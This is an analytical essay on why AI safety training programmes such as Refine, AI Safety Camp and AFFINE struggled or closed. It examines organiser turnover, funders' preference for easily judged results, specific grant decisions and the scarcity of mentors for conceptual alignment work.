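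The unpaid edition had 159 participants, more than any before it, according to AI Safety Camp's *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10*. That was about 80 per organiser, roughly twice as many as a year earlier. AI Safety Camp's figures for each edition show that participants rated their satisfaction at 4.05 out of 5, up from 3.88 for the previous edition, which had three organisers. Only 44 people filled out the form, and the happier ones may have been more likely to respond. Even so, the tired organisers evidently ran a decent programme.

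The camp had been through worse in 2019, when it held its third edition in a Spanish hotel. Ellen recalled in *11th edition of AI Safety Camp* that he was "burned out" during that edition. He considered it one of the two lowest-quality editions, along with the 2020 edition, which COVID forced online. He was asking donors to support the camp, so he had little reason to exaggerate its problems. The third edition had eight organisers, more than any other, which suggests that a large team doesn't reliably prevent burnout.

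Linsefors stopped organising after the tenth edition, in 2025. She explained in a reply to Ellen's appeal that she was mainly tired of organising and wanted to do other things. "After running the same event a couple of times, I stop feeling inspired," she wrote, and said that continuing after that became very draining. She added that this was normal for her and that she still thought the camp was great.

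Her account is about both exhaustion and better uses of her time, and the two are probably often mixed. It is the most direct explanation anyone has given of why an organiser might stop after one or two rounds. But she was describing only herself, and other founders may be different. No similar account seems to exist from the people who ran the CAIS Philosophy Fellowship or the AI Safety Research Program, so there is no basis for attributing burnout to them.

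### What kept the camp going

AI Safety Camp had a high turnover of organisers from the beginning.

| Edition | Start | Organisers | Of these, also involved in the previous edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2018 | 6 | – |
| 2 | October 2018 | 6, plus Ellen as adviser | 2, including Ellen |
| 3 | April 2019 | 8 | 3 |
| 4 | May 2020 | 7 | 1 |
| 5 | January 2021 | 5 | 2 |
| 6 | January 2022 | 4 | 1 |
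| 7 | October 2022 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | January 2023 | 3 | 2 |
| 9 | January 2024 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | January 2025 | 3 | 2 |

According to the names AI Safety Camp lists for each edition, 29 people helped organise the first ten. Of the 28 who joined before the tenth, 21 worked on only one edition and four on two. Many may have intended to help with only one. Still, if the camp had depended on one of these 25 people, it would probably have closed as early as Refine did.

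Shimi was one of the 21. He and three others organised the camp's sixth edition, which ended on 5 June 2022, two months before Refine began. Two of the other organisers stayed on to run the seventh edition that October without him. Shimi left both programmes within a year, but only Refine, where he had been the only mentor, closed.

Ellen was involved in all ten editions. For a time he and Linsefors were the whole team, and he did all the fundraising, because she had stopped making grant applications after some bad experiences. Linsefors has guessed that without someone committed for the long term, the camp would have about a 50% chance of dying out each year, simply for lack of organisers. At that rate, three in four such programmes would be gone within two years. The chance of lasting the eight years from the first edition to the eleventh would be

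0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.004,

or about one in 250. The 50% is only a guess, but even with a 25% risk each year, just one programme in ten would last that long.

The camp thus depended on one person too, but Ellen stayed. His support for projects that aim to stop or pause AI development was part of why Austin Chen, who gave $1,000 for the eleventh edition, hesitated to give more. Chen was also unsure what to make of Linsefors's departure. He wondered about a vicious circle in which organisers leave for lack of money and donors hold back for lack of organisers. Linsefors replied that money wasn't her main reason for leaving, but the circle is plausible for other programmes, which would then lose funding and organisers together.

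It also helped that the camp needed less and less from its organisers. Research leads now propose the projects, interview applicants and run their own teams, so the organisers no longer select participants, which used to be their most time-consuming task. They still comment on every proposal, which AI Safety Camp has called its biggest bottleneck, and they spend more than half their time on communications and logistics. But in a bad year they could leave the teams alone once the projects had started. Shimi couldn't have done that at Refine, where frequent discussion with the mentor was the core of the programme.

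In its 2025 budget, AI Safety Camp treated keeping its organisers as a goal in itself. With $15,000 in new donations and about $21,000 left over from past editions, Ellen would get $18,000, as would Robert Kralisch, an independent alignment researcher who had joined for the tenth edition. In return, they would support ten projects and not look for other jobs. For $40,000 they would run a full edition with 25 projects, and for $70,000 they would hire a third organiser. The camp argued that keeping the team together would cost less than letting it break up and rebuilding the programme later.

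AI Safety Camp planned to look for another organiser if donations reached its upper goal of $180,000. The help would be useful, since AI Safety Camp says Kralisch assessed 31 project proposals himself for one recent edition. Donors gave $45,115, enough for an edition but not for the extra organiser. The eleventh camp ran online from January to April 2026, as planned, and by then the organisers were raising money for a twelfth.

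### Nobody to take over Refine

Shimi had not meant to remain Refine's only mentor. In July he wrote that the generalist mentors were "currently me" and that researchers who study how science makes progress would be well suited to the role. He was building a team of such people at Conjecture and thought its work and programmes like Refine would greatly benefit each other.

By November, the epistemology team had become the main thing he could spend his time on instead of Refine, and he considered its work more important. Any colleagues he might have asked to take over Refine would have faced the same choice, because they did that work too. Conjecture already handled the operations and could presumably have continued, but nobody was left to do the mentoring.

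An outsider could still have restarted the programme using the schedule, reading list and account of its faults that Shimi had published. In 2024, two people discussing MATS's hiring report thought a longer version might be worthwhile. One warned that it would demand a lot of whoever ran it, and would have been comfortable running it only if participants were unlikely to miss something better. The other offered to help design it, write parts of the grant applications and perhaps do some mentoring if somebody else took the lead.

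## Funders' preference for results that are easy to judge

Anyone who restarted Refine after 2022 would have needed a grant, but would have had few results to cite in the application. The first cohort had produced about 25 forum posts and two research bets, and Refine's founder had concluded that the pilot failed. A grantmaker who didn't specialise in alignment theory would have struggled to tell whether the posts were any good. Some conceptual researchers think their work loses out on funding because funders want legible output, meaning results whose quality an outsider can judge quickly, such as a published paper or a benchmark score.

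### Experiments, legible output and known people

This complaint often merges three claims: that funders prefer experiments to theory, results that outsiders can judge, and people with a track record. They are easy to confuse because all three preferences tend to favour the same applicants. But a theorem is fairly easy to judge, since a mathematician can check its proof line by line, and a funder may be willing to support a well-known theorist whose work it can't follow.

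| Applicant | Would a preference for experiments help? | Would a preference for legible output help? | Would a preference for known people help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer with a new benchmark | Yes | Yes | No |
| Newcomer with a proof that others can check | No | Yes | No |
| Respected theorist whose work few people understand | No | No | Yes |
| Refine after its first cohort | No | No | Partly, because funders knew Shimi |

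A funder that simply prefers experiments would refuse to fund a theory incubator's second cohort even if the first had gone well, but it would probably have refused the first too. So this preference can explain a closure after one cohort only if it changed between the two funding decisions, or if a different funder had to pay for the second cohort.

Funders' demand for results that are easy to judge is a greater threat when an incubator seeks renewal, because its second application has to describe results as well as a plan. After three months, people running experiments on models may have a paper or a piece of software, while people looking for a new way to frame the alignment problem may have a better list of questions and several ideas they have rejected. Refine told participants to drop weak ideas quickly, so someone could do what Shimi wanted and still finish with little to show a funder.

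A preference for known people helps a new programme whose founder has a good reputation, but the programme may lose that advantage when the founder leaves. The preference also affects participants. Refine expected its participants to apply for their own grants, and if funders had rejected them for being unknown, the incubator would have looked unsuccessful too.

### Why a higher bar hurts theory more

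Even a funder with no prejudice against theory could end up dropping theory programmes. To use invented numbers, suppose it thinks one new programme in four is good. The probability of an impressive result in the first cohort is 0.8 for a good experimental programme and 0.2 for a bad one. Theory takes longer, so the probability is 0.2 for a good theory programme and 0.1 for a bad one.

If a theory programme has nothing impressive to show, the chance that it is good is

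(0.25 × 0.8) / (0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.9) ≈ 0.23.

The numerator is the chance that a programme is good and has nothing to show, and the denominator is the chance that a theory programme, good or bad, has nothing to show. The same method gives the other figures.

| First cohort | Chance that the programme is good |
|---|---|
| Theory, impressive result | 40% |
| Theory, no impressive result | 23% |
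| Experimental, impressive result | 57% |
| Experimental, no impressive result | 8% |

If the funder renews every programme with at least a 20% chance of being good, it will renew all the theory programmes but only about a third of the experimental ones. If money gets scarce and the funder raises this threshold to 50%, it will drop every theory programme and renew the same experimental ones.

A short theory programme is fairly safe while money is plentiful, because nobody expects much from it yet. But theory is hard to judge, so when funders raise their standards, the programme can't produce strong enough evidence to meet them. This could have happened when funders raised their standards after the collapse of FTX.

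A longer programme might avoid this problem. If a good theory programme produced an impressive result half the time, and a bad one still only one time in ten, the chance that a programme with such a result was good would rise to about 63%. But the organisers would first have to persuade a funder to pay for the extra months.

### The argument that funders reward legible work

The organisers of AFFINE, the 2026 seminar on alignment theory, say that status and funding both favour work that is easy to judge, and they criticise training programmes that expect results within months. They think a newcomer to such an unsettled field can reliably meet that deadline only by accepting an existing framing of the problem too early and doing ordinary science within it. They think this matters more now that AI models are good at well-specified problems, because people can contribute most by finding the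 right questions.

AFFINE's organisers told participants that nobody would judge them on output. At first the participants didn't believe this and tried to work out what the organisers secretly wanted. This suggests that the pressure to produce something visible is strong enough that people still feel it in a programme designed to remove it. However, newcomers could have learned to expect that pressure from universities or employers as easily as from AI safety funders.

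John Wentworth, one of Refine's five outside judges, described in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) how funders' preference for easily judged results could affect research. He imagined two new researchers, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months studying how to get an AI system to reveal what it knows, understands why this is hard and correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere. She then moves to another subject, burns out or loses her funding. Bob spends the same months on AI debate and gets small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep funding him. If this happens across a field, most people end up working on easy problems, whether or not those are the important ones.

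Alice and her funders in Wentworth's story are both right, since she has no results and no way forward. Because nobody has to make a foolish decision, the argument is more convincing than a complaint about narrow-minded grantmakers, but this also weakens the case for blaming funders. Wentworth himself thought the main problem was recruitment, because too few newcomers had the technical skill to make progress on the hard problems. He also thought people avoided those problems on their own, before any funder had seen their work.

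One reviewer replied that much of what Wentworth dismissed as searching where the light is good was a sensible preference for problems that people can solve. If so, a funder that supports Bob may be making the right choice. Another reviewer found much of the argument insightful, but thought that people could also do great alignment work by following their curiosity, without aiming directly at the whole problem.

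tsvibt, who has worked on AGI alignment for about a decade, writes in *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* (2025) that the most important problems "tend to be illegible" and that people who work on them should expect less funding, less mentorship and fewer collaborators. tsvibt suggests doing some legible work on the side to compensate.

Unlike many people who make this argument, tsvibt doesn't count mathematics as neglected. tsvibt thinks researchers who discuss only "nice, empirical, mathematical things" are also avoiding the central difficulty, which is that minds are large and strange and nobody has good concepts for them. In a comment, tsvibt compared most agent foundations work to mathematicians playing around in ancient Greece when the goal is to reach the moon, which is healthy and eventually relevant but extremely slow. On this view,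 a funder could fund a lot of mathematical research and still neglect the work that matters most.

*Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the 2026 announcement that the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) would shut, explains that grantmakers rarely understand any area deeply without many years of prior experience. This makes it hard for them to become confident in promising ideas that others overlook or consider "low status". The LTFF had tried to address this by relying on part-time managers who spent most of their working lives doing research or running organisations. The manager who wrote the announcement still thought full-time grantmaking was a poor way to develop such understanding.

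Grantmakers may also have become less interested in training itself. In July 2023, Wentworth reported in *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* that money had recently become scarce, so grants for recruiting and training junior people made much less sense to grantmakers. He was relaying casual conversations and wasn't a grantmaker himself. If he was right, even an incubator that trained people to run experiments would have faced this problem in 2023.

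### Why funders refused AI Safety Camp

Funders' refusals to support AI Safety Camp are the best documented in this part of the field. People on several sides have explained publicly why they did or didn't want to fund it. The refusals are an imperfect test of whether funders prefer results that are easy to judge, because the camp covered everything from agent foundations to copyright litigation.

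In *Funding case AI Safety Camp*, the organisers attributed the refusals largely to differences in taste. Remmelt Ellen thought that Open Philanthropy wanted to support university courses, carefully selected young people and a particular style of communication, while the camp took a wide range of people and didn't try to pick out the most promising. He had also heard that another training organisation, which he didn't name, had to choose research topics Open Philanthropy's staff liked in order to get money. He and Linda Linsefors weren't prepared to do that. He admitted that the camp had spent little time explaining its views to funders.

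Linsefors has objected to the idea that there must be something wrong with anyone who can't get funding in AI safety. She argued that funders have particular tastes, which don't represent what most people in the field consider good work.

Oliver Habryka, who evaluated the camp for the LTFF, gave a different explanation. He had assessed the project leads and their teams directly, and he was unexcited by nearly all of them. He considered funding only the teams he liked, but there were so few that he recommended against a grant. He thought the project leads were markedly worse than in earlier years, and he still felt good about the LTFF's grants to earlier camps.

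By Habryka's account, he didn't want to rely on the record of past camps, because the projects had changed and he could judge the new ones himself. That doesn't fit a simple preference for legible output or a track record, since the camp had both to some extent. It had commissioned an assessment from Arb Research, a consultancy, and an early result put the cost of each new AI safety researcher the camp produced at roughly $12,000 to $30,000, a figure an outsider could easily have used. Habryka might have judged the new projects badly, but he was using his own research taste, as people who complain about legibility usually want grantmakers to do.

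Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, criticized the camp's publication record in his comments on the 2024 appeal by Remmelt and Linsefors. He pointed out that only two of the papers the camp listed were from after 2021. One was in a journal he considered second-tier, and the other was in a conference workshop. He thought this was poor output given that a recent edition had 52 participants.

The organisers replied that they didn't aim for papers in selective journals, and that most of the camp's value came from what its participants went on to do. They counted about 50 pieces of research from past camps, including forum posts. A researcher at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, added that the earlier camps hadn't produced many papers either, so the number of papers couldn't show that the programme had got worse. Six of the camp's alumni worked at Apollo at the time, including its two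 co-founders.

Kwa also thought that people had historically found it hard to choose useful alignment research without experiments to guide them, so a camp with many conceptual projects needed organisers with especially good judgement. He doubted Ellen's judgement because Ellen kept promoting another writer's arguments about the limits of controlling AI, which Kwa considered obviously unsound. Ellen defended the arguments but conceded that he had shared some of the posts about them before they were clear enough.

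Habryka later said Ellen himself was the main reason for not supporting the camp. He thought it reasonable to want to stop AI development, but found Ellen's arguments incomprehensible and too confident, and had heard of people hesitating to join the camp because of him. Ellen replied that the criticism was vague. Another organiser said she herself wouldn't have rejected any of the projects Ellen had accepted so far. An Open Philanthropy employee who had evaluated the camp said the organisers' involvement in protests played no part in Open Philanthropy's refusal, but didn't say what the reasons were.

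A former participant argued that the camp's stipends, which made up most of its largest budget, were unnecessary in a part-time programme. The participant also thought that the camp accepted weak project leads, and that its mix of technical research and advocacy made it hard for donors to support only the part they liked. The organisers replied that they wanted to start projects that wouldn't otherwise happen, and weren't trying to attract prominent researchers.

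Funders were often willing to pay for projects that came out of the camp. According to *Funding case AI Safety Camp 11*, projects that started there later received $1.4 million in grants. The LTFF gave $125,000 to a single project on modularity from the sixth camp, more than the $72,500 it gave the camp itself in December 2022. The project already had a team and some results, so it was easier to judge than next year's unknown participants. Similarly, the LTFF supported two of Refine's participants afterwards.

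These disputes offer little evidence that funders rejected AI Safety Camp because its results were hard to judge. Habryka, who gave the clearest account of any evaluator, understood the projects well enough to judge them and disliked them. He later objected mainly to Ellen. Funders probably cared more about backing people they had heard of, and the camp deliberately worked with project leads they hadn't.

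### Paying for theory on trust

The LTFF did fund conceptual work that its managers couldn't judge. Bergal and colleagues describe a $100,000 grant to Vanessa Kosoy, whose learning-theoretic agenda uses the mathematics of machine learning to study what a safe agent would be. The grant paid half of her stipend for two years, and MIRI paid the other half. The LTFF had given her a similar amount in late 2020.

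Habryka evaluated this grant too. He had engaged relatively little with Kosoy's main work, found it technically dense and hadn't met anyone else who could explain it to him fairly simply. He relied mainly on good references and on her comments in other online discussions, which seemed to him to show a deep understanding of alignment. He warned that he was deferring to others so heavily that he didn't much trust his own predictions about what the work would achieve.

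Kosoy's case is strong evidence against a general bias towards experiments, and against the idea that funders refuse work they can't understand. But it also shows how much Kosoy's reputation mattered, because Habryka would have had almost no basis for judging a newcomer with the same mathematics and no references.

The LTFF also approved $220,000 for Alexander Turner, who had proved theorems about when AI systems would tend to seek power and was now studying how training shapes a model's values. Habryka strongly disagreed with Turner's choice of research directions but thought the grants to Turner were probably among the fund's best in recent years. He had read some of the work and found it better than he expected, and he thought grantmakers should encourage people who prove them partly wrong.

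Habryka regretted how formal Turner's papers on power-seeking were, because the academic style had led people to overestimate the strength of the results. A grantmaker who wanted only legible output would have had no reason to object. But Habryka evidently wasn't willing to pay just anyone to think. He had set stipends below industry pay partly to discourage people who might use a grant to avoid supervision and get by without much legible progress.

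| Recipient | What the funder could rely on without judging the theory itself |
|---|---|
| Refine | Shimi's earlier research, which the LTFF liked |
| Vanessa Kosoy | References, online discussions and MIRI's support |
| PIBBSS | Strong mentors who wanted to take part |
| CAIS Philosophy Fellowship | A known host and fellows with academic careers |
| Retreat for winners of a theory contest | The contest's own selection of winners |

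For the retreat, Bergal thought there was a straightforward case that the contest winners would be unusually likely to contribute to alignment. The contest was about how to get an AI system to reveal what it knows, the problem Alice fails to solve in Wentworth's story.

These substitutes can be reasonable, since a grantmaker may learn more from good researchers' references than from a quick look at an unfamiliar proof. But an incubator for newcomers has fewer such substitutes to offer than most applicants. Its participants have no agendas yet, few people can vouch for them, and it has no list of famous mentors. A funder has to trust the founder, and at Refine the founder no longer wanted to run the programme.

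Coefficient Giving has funded at least one training programme with very little track record. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2025) describes a first grant of $250,000 in 2019 to the programme that became MATS, then a side project by a few students. The published records that name MATS begin in late 2021 with smaller amounts, so the letter may refer to an earlier version of the project. Funders are also more likely to recall speculative grants that worked out than ones that didn't.

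No public record shows that Refine applied for money for a second cohort, so it can't be shown that funders closed it by refusing. Their preference for results that are easy to judge may have discouraged Shimi from applying, since Conjecture had already complained about the months it spent making its research easier for funders to follow. But he judged the cohort a failure for not producing radically new agendas, a standard no outsider could apply quickly, and nobody had asked him for a paper or a benchmark.

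Funders' preference for results that are easy to judge explains the Philosophy Fellowship's closure even less well. The fellowship produced 21 papers, which are about as easy to judge as a conceptual programme's results can be, but it ran only once.

### Money for theory in 2025 and 2026

Nobody seems to have published a figure for theory's share of AI safety grants. Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks* cites an analysis that found that 68% of Open Philanthropy's $28 million in technical AI safety grants in 2024 went to evaluations and benchmarks. That leaves about $9 million for everything else, including theory. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* gives a somewhat higher figure, about $12 million, for the organisation's technical alignment and oversight projects that year. The two analyses probably drew their categories differently.

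The 68% is consistent with a preference for work that is easy to judge, since benchmark results are easy to judge almost by definition. But it could also reflect who applied and what the work cost. Testing large models takes computing power and engineers, while a theorist may need only a salary. Showing a preference would require comparing how often Open Philanthropy accepted theoretical and experimental proposals of similar quality, and it hasn't published those numbers. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) puts about 86% of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommendations in AI, but it can't show a preference either, because it sorts them by cause rather than method.

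In 2025, Open Philanthropy invited proposals for technical research and expected to spend roughly $40 million in five months. *Open Philanthropy Technical AI Safety RFP* listed areas including conceptual clarity about AI risks, the theory of why training favours some solutions over others, and "new moonshots for aligning superintelligence". Open Philanthropy was also willing to help start new research organisations. Its *A Call for AI Safety Research* encouraged people to apply even if they had barely thought about the topics.

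Theory and newcomers were both eligible, but not every topic had the same chance. Open Philanthropy starred its favourites among the 21 areas in its *TAIS RFP* (2025) and warned that it would set a high bar for some others. An incubator would also have had trouble describing its research in advance, because its purpose was to find a topic.

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has since grown very quickly. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists 226 grants from it in 2025, totaling $400 million and averaging almost $1.8 million, with about $1 billion expected in 2026. The bulletin counts 70 people working on these grants, so each would have to distribute about $14 million on average in 2026.

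A large funder can run short of time to evaluate applications before it runs short of money. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient Giving closed an open call so that its staff could spend more time on strategy and on finding people for projects it wants to exist. This shortage puts small theory programmes at a disadvantage even if funders like theory. Such a programme might need only a few hundred thousand dollars, but a grantmaker could spend as long trying to understand it as evaluating a grant ten times the size.

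The largest recent test of support for theory was the Alignment Project, which the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) launched in July 2025 with over £15 million from governments, companies and philanthropists. AISI chose research areas that it thought the safety community underrated. My Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project* lists these from the most theoretical to the most empirical, starting with information theory and cryptography, then computational complexity, economic theory and learning theory, and then work on models.

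UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, about one in thirteen, after raising the total funding to £27 million. In one project, Dirk Bergemann at Yale and Stephen Morris at MIT are using the economics of incentives and information to study how to control AI systems. In another, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a method meant to make the results of training easier to predict.

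This funding is good evidence that large funders will pay for theory. However, much of that theory comes from established disciplines, where experts agree on what counts as a good result, and the examples AISI highlighted come from well-known researchers. AISI also judged proposals on feasibility, "actionability" and the team's ability. Refine's participants would have done badly on the first two, because they didn't yet have a project to assess.

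Funding may also be irregular. In its announcement of 20 February 2026, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the government promised a second round. According to a later notice on UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, applications are closed and a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants.

The LTFF, which had paid for Refine, was meanwhile closing. Its managers had other work they considered more valuable, and some of the grants they liked best, including grants to individuals and for-profit companies, were legally awkward for the charity that housed the fund. A programme like Refine, with five people on stipends inside a for-profit company, could easily have raised both problems, which are unrelated to how easy its research was to judge.

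About $2.8 million of the LTFF's remaining money was to go to existing applicants and similar projects, mostly through Lightcone Commons, a new platform that Habryka started. Evaluators rank projects, and each funder decides which evaluators to trust and how much. This could suit unusual theoretical work, because a project may need only one enthusiastic evaluator whom a funder trusts, rather than a committee's agreement. The first round was expected to give out $15 million to $25 million, with further rounds about every three months.

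Another $0.9 million went towards the new Transformative AI Fund, which has full-time staff and takes applications at any time. It aims to support early projects, accepts that most will achieve little, and seeks ideas that no funder thought to request. An incubator would fit that description. The fund's grants will typically be below $150,000, enough to cover five people's stipends for three months at Refine's rate, but less than the $234,121 award that may have paid for Refine.

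## Too few suitable mentors

Besides funding, an incubator needs mentors who can tell when participants' ideas don't work. A suitable mentor must understand the alignment problem deeply, be able to judge unfamiliar ideas, and have the time. Many people meet only one or two of these conditions. A well-known alignment researcher may understand the problem deeply but have no free hours. A professor of information theory may be good at judging new mathematics but know little about alignment. A newcomer who has read about alignment for two years has time and some understanding, but can't yet judge unfamiliar ideas well because they haven't seen enough of them fail.

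In an apprenticeship such as MATS, the mentor chooses the subject and so has less need to judge unfamiliar ideas. Incubator mentors need that ability more, so suitable ones are rarer, and nobody seems to have counted them.

### What was scarce in 2022 and what is scarce now

In Conjecture's July 2022 account of the model behind Refine, Shimi called established conceptual researchers a "scarce resource" and wanted to avoid overusing them. These researchers understood the problem but had little time. That summer, MATS accepted every mentor applicant and a third of fellow applicants.

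Many more people now offer to mentor. MATS accepted only 27% of its prospective mentors for winter 2026. For the following summer, it planned for 100 mentors and 120 fellows.

| Programme | Participants | Mentors | Participants per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refine, 2022 | 5 | 1 | 5.0 |
| PIBBSS, 2022 | 20 | 14 | 1.4 |
| PIBBSS, 2023 | 18 | 11 | 1.6 |
| AFFINE, spring 2026 | 30 | 19 | 1.6 |
| MATS, summer 2026 | 120 | 100 | 1.2 |

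The ratios would stay low even if mentors were severely scarce, because a mentored programme usually admits only as many people as its mentors will take. With fewer mentors, it would reject more applicants.

According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, though between 2,000 and 2,500 people should complete one in 2026. Many fellowships also accept fewer people than they have room for, which suggests that places aren't the only limit. Some mentors may prefer an empty place to a fellow who would need a lot of help.

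MATS heard something similar when it interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. Interviewees said that even with enough money, a senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before the quality of supervision falls, so organisations look for people who need very little supervision. These were impressions, mostly about employees, and MATS trains people for many of the same organisations. Still, the interviews suggest that senior people's time remains scarce.

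Conceptual work has fewer mentors than the totals suggest. MATS's theory track for autumn 2026 had at least eight streams, but they ranged from AI welfare to the mathematics of neural network training. One was Abram Demski's agent foundations stream, which studies when people can justifiably trust an AI system. By default, Demski would meet each fellow alone for one hour a week and in a group for two more. Another mentor planned to spend about two days a week with fellows in person.

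Some mentors welcome people without a topic. In a discussion of MATS, one mentor recalled spending a 2017 internship mostly thinking about AI safety, and had recently picked fellows who seemed happy to do the same. But a newcomer with no technical background replied that finding a mentor who would allow this had been incredibly difficult, because most seemed to want to test specific hypotheses.

Established researchers had little time to spare in 2022, and they still do. People willing to mentor are now much easier to find, at least for experimental work. But an incubator most needs mentors who can judge a stranger's half-formed theory, and they were probably rare in 2022 and probably still are.

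### Refine's single generalist

Shimi responded to the shortage by doing the mentoring himself, as a generalist, so that established researchers would only have to look at the results. Five had agreed to judge some of the work.

Refine's cohort of five wouldn't have needed much of the experts' time. With an hour each per week, a common rate in MATS's theory track, they would need 50 hours of individual mentoring over ten weeks. With three hours each per week, which some fellows at the Alignment Research Center get, they would need 150. Split among Refine's five judges, that is 10 to 30 hours per judge. Busy researchers might well have agreed to this, so the general shortage of mentors didn't make a programme of Refine's size impossible.

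An hour of mentoring probably achieves less in an incubator than in an apprenticeship. In Conjecture's retrospective, Shimi described the "translation effort" mentors needed to make participants' ideas relevant to alignment.

Suppose a participant thinks the immune system holds a lesson for AI safety. The mentor has to learn enough immunology to follow the analogy, work out what it implies about AI systems, and decide whether the part of the problem it addresses matters. If it doesn't, they have to look together for a more relevant version of the idea. A specialist who hands out projects has already done most of this work.

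Shimi wanted strange ideas, which take longer to translate. His job would have been even harder if the cohort had included a linguist or a sociologist, as he would have liked. The broader introduction to alignment that he proposed would have helped, but he would probably still have needed another mentor or a smaller group.

Having only one mentor also made it harder to keep participants from absorbing someone else's assumptions. They spent much of their time on two of Shimi's topics. They talked to many other researchers, but only Shimi had the job of criticising their ideas every week, so a participant who shared one of his blind spots could easily have kept it. Two generalists who disagreed would have protected participants better than one who tried to be neutral.

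Shimi stopped running Refine because he preferred other work. The shortage of mentors made his own mentoring less effective and left nobody to replace him, but he didn't list it among his reasons for stopping, and none of this is evidence that it caused the closure. He also praised MATS for training conceptual researchers on a larger scale, which it did with specialist mentors.

### Less experienced project leads

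Another way to cope with the shortage is to divide the mentor's job. In *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations?*, a November 2023 dialogue, three researchers discussed a plan they called Reverse MATS. They saw many junior people who had read plenty about alignment but had no mentor, and many experienced academics in relevant fields who knew nothing about alignment. A junior person could work as an academic's research assistant, and together they would look for a connection between alignment and the academic's field.

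The academic would contribute research judgement, and the assistant would contribute knowledge of alignment. A busy newcomer from another field might otherwise build a whole research programme on a mistake that a well-read beginner would spot. One of the three doubted that these pairs should be the main part of the plan. The plan would first have to attract the right academics, which would probably take workshops, conferences and personal contacts.

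At AI Safety Camp, research leads propose their own projects and run the teams, and many of them aren't well known. The camp's organisers have argued that programmes like MATS compete for a small pool of famous mentors. They think that after MATS has chosen, dozens of potential mentors and hundreds of people worth mentoring are still available.

For its tenth camp, AI Safety Camp planned to invite proposals in September and help applicants improve them in October. People would apply to join the teams in November, and the leads would interview them in December. Remmelt and Linsefors reported that the previous camp had started with 130 participants in 26 projects, an average of five per project.

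When the organisers defended the camp in 2024, they raised the objection that beginners end up leading beginners. They replied that leading a project is easier than mentoring, because a lead has to write a plan with the organisers' help and carry it out with a team, while a mentor has to give people general guidance on research. Leads must also work on the projects themselves, which the organisers thought largely made up for the leads' lack of experience. They also thought participants would learn by doing.

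The objection is exaggerated but has some basis. AI Safety Camp requires leads of research projects to have some research experience, such as a year of a PhD, so they aren't complete beginners. But having completed an earlier camp also counts, so somebody could join as a newcomer one year and lead a team the next, after about three months of part-time research.

People who have looked at the projects disagree about their quality. A former participant, whose own camp had relied on established mentors, was surprised to find the ninth camp's projects no worse on average, though he said he had only glanced through them. He had donated €5,000 to the camp. Habryka thought the leads had got markedly worse.

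AI Safety Camp reports that its tenth camp's projects led to published papers, grants for further work and full-time jobs in AI safety. That is good evidence that little-known leads can run useful projects. It doesn't show how the same participants would have done with better mentors, and the organisers had an incentive to highlight the successes. They also mentioned one participant who regretted joining and would rather have spent the time learning something else.

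AI Safety Camp's model suits conceptual research less well, because a lead needs a plan that the organisers can discuss before the team exists. Such a plan is simple enough to write for a YouTube channel of short videos, one of the projects the camp listed for 2026, and possible for a well-defined question in agent foundations. A Refine participant, who didn't have a question yet, would have struggled to write one.

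The research lead model saves a great deal of expert time after the proposal stage, but the organisers still comment on every proposal, so they have to be good at judging unfamiliar ideas.

### Participants who teach one another

AFFINE, held in a Czech château in spring 2026, relied more on its participants. *AFFINE a retrospective* says that there aren't many "truly good mentors to go around", but the organisers' bigger objection to ordinary mentoring was that it doesn't encourage people to take the initiative.

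They built an app that collected reading material and let participants mark topics they were willing to explain. Anyone who wanted to understand a topic could then arrange a session with someone who had marked it. According to the organisers, most of the learning happened this way. Explaining an idea also helps the teacher, who has to reorganise it in their own mind. Talks and workshops took up four days of the week, and participants ran their own sessions on two more.

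AFFINE had 19 mentors, according to its retrospective, including Demski, Vanessa Kosoy and Richard Ngo, although three were organisers and some stayed only briefly. Even so, it had more mentors per participant than Refine. AFFINE's *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* (2026) had listed a large pool of mentors among the programme's safeguards against failure. One commenter thought much of the programme's success would depend on which mentors it could get.

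AFFINE may have found it hard to get mentors. Seven of the first twelve mentors named in its call for applications are not on the final list, including Steve Byrnes and Ramana Kumar, two of Refine's outside judges. They may have had other commitments or helped in some smaller way, but this is what one would expect if experts like the idea of mentoring but don't have enough time for it.

In the organisers' survey, participants rated how strongly they would recommend AFFINE at an average of 9.1 out of 10, and its effect on their understanding of alignment at 8.6. Its long-term effects on their productivity and mental state averaged 8 and 8.1. A month later, they were still in touch with an average of 7.3 people from the seminar and had followed through on most of their plans.

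These figures show that participants enjoyed the seminar and felt they had learned a lot, but not whether anyone became better at alignment research. A month is too short to judge a long-term effect. The organisers didn't report how many of the thirty had answered. The survey also can't separate the value of peer teaching from that of the mentors or of spending a month with people they liked. The organisers wrote that the numbers didn't matter and that they couldn't measure their main goal of getting people to think freely.

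Participants can teach each other only what at least one of them already knows. Someone who has studied Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being useful once people aim at it, can explain it to the others. Judging whether a new theory of agency is promising is much harder, and thirty newcomers may all be wrong about it.

Johannes C. Mayer made a similar criticism before the seminar. Mayer had tried to teach alignment research and found that people avoided the hard problems by working on easier ones or studying more mathematics. Mayer thought the proposal didn't explain how to teach the skills they lacked. Mateusz Bagiński, who created AFFINE, replied that the seminar would concentrate on understanding the problem. He said the organisers would also put a lot of effort into teaching research skills, but he didn't expect most people to acquire them. Mayer later joined as a mentor.

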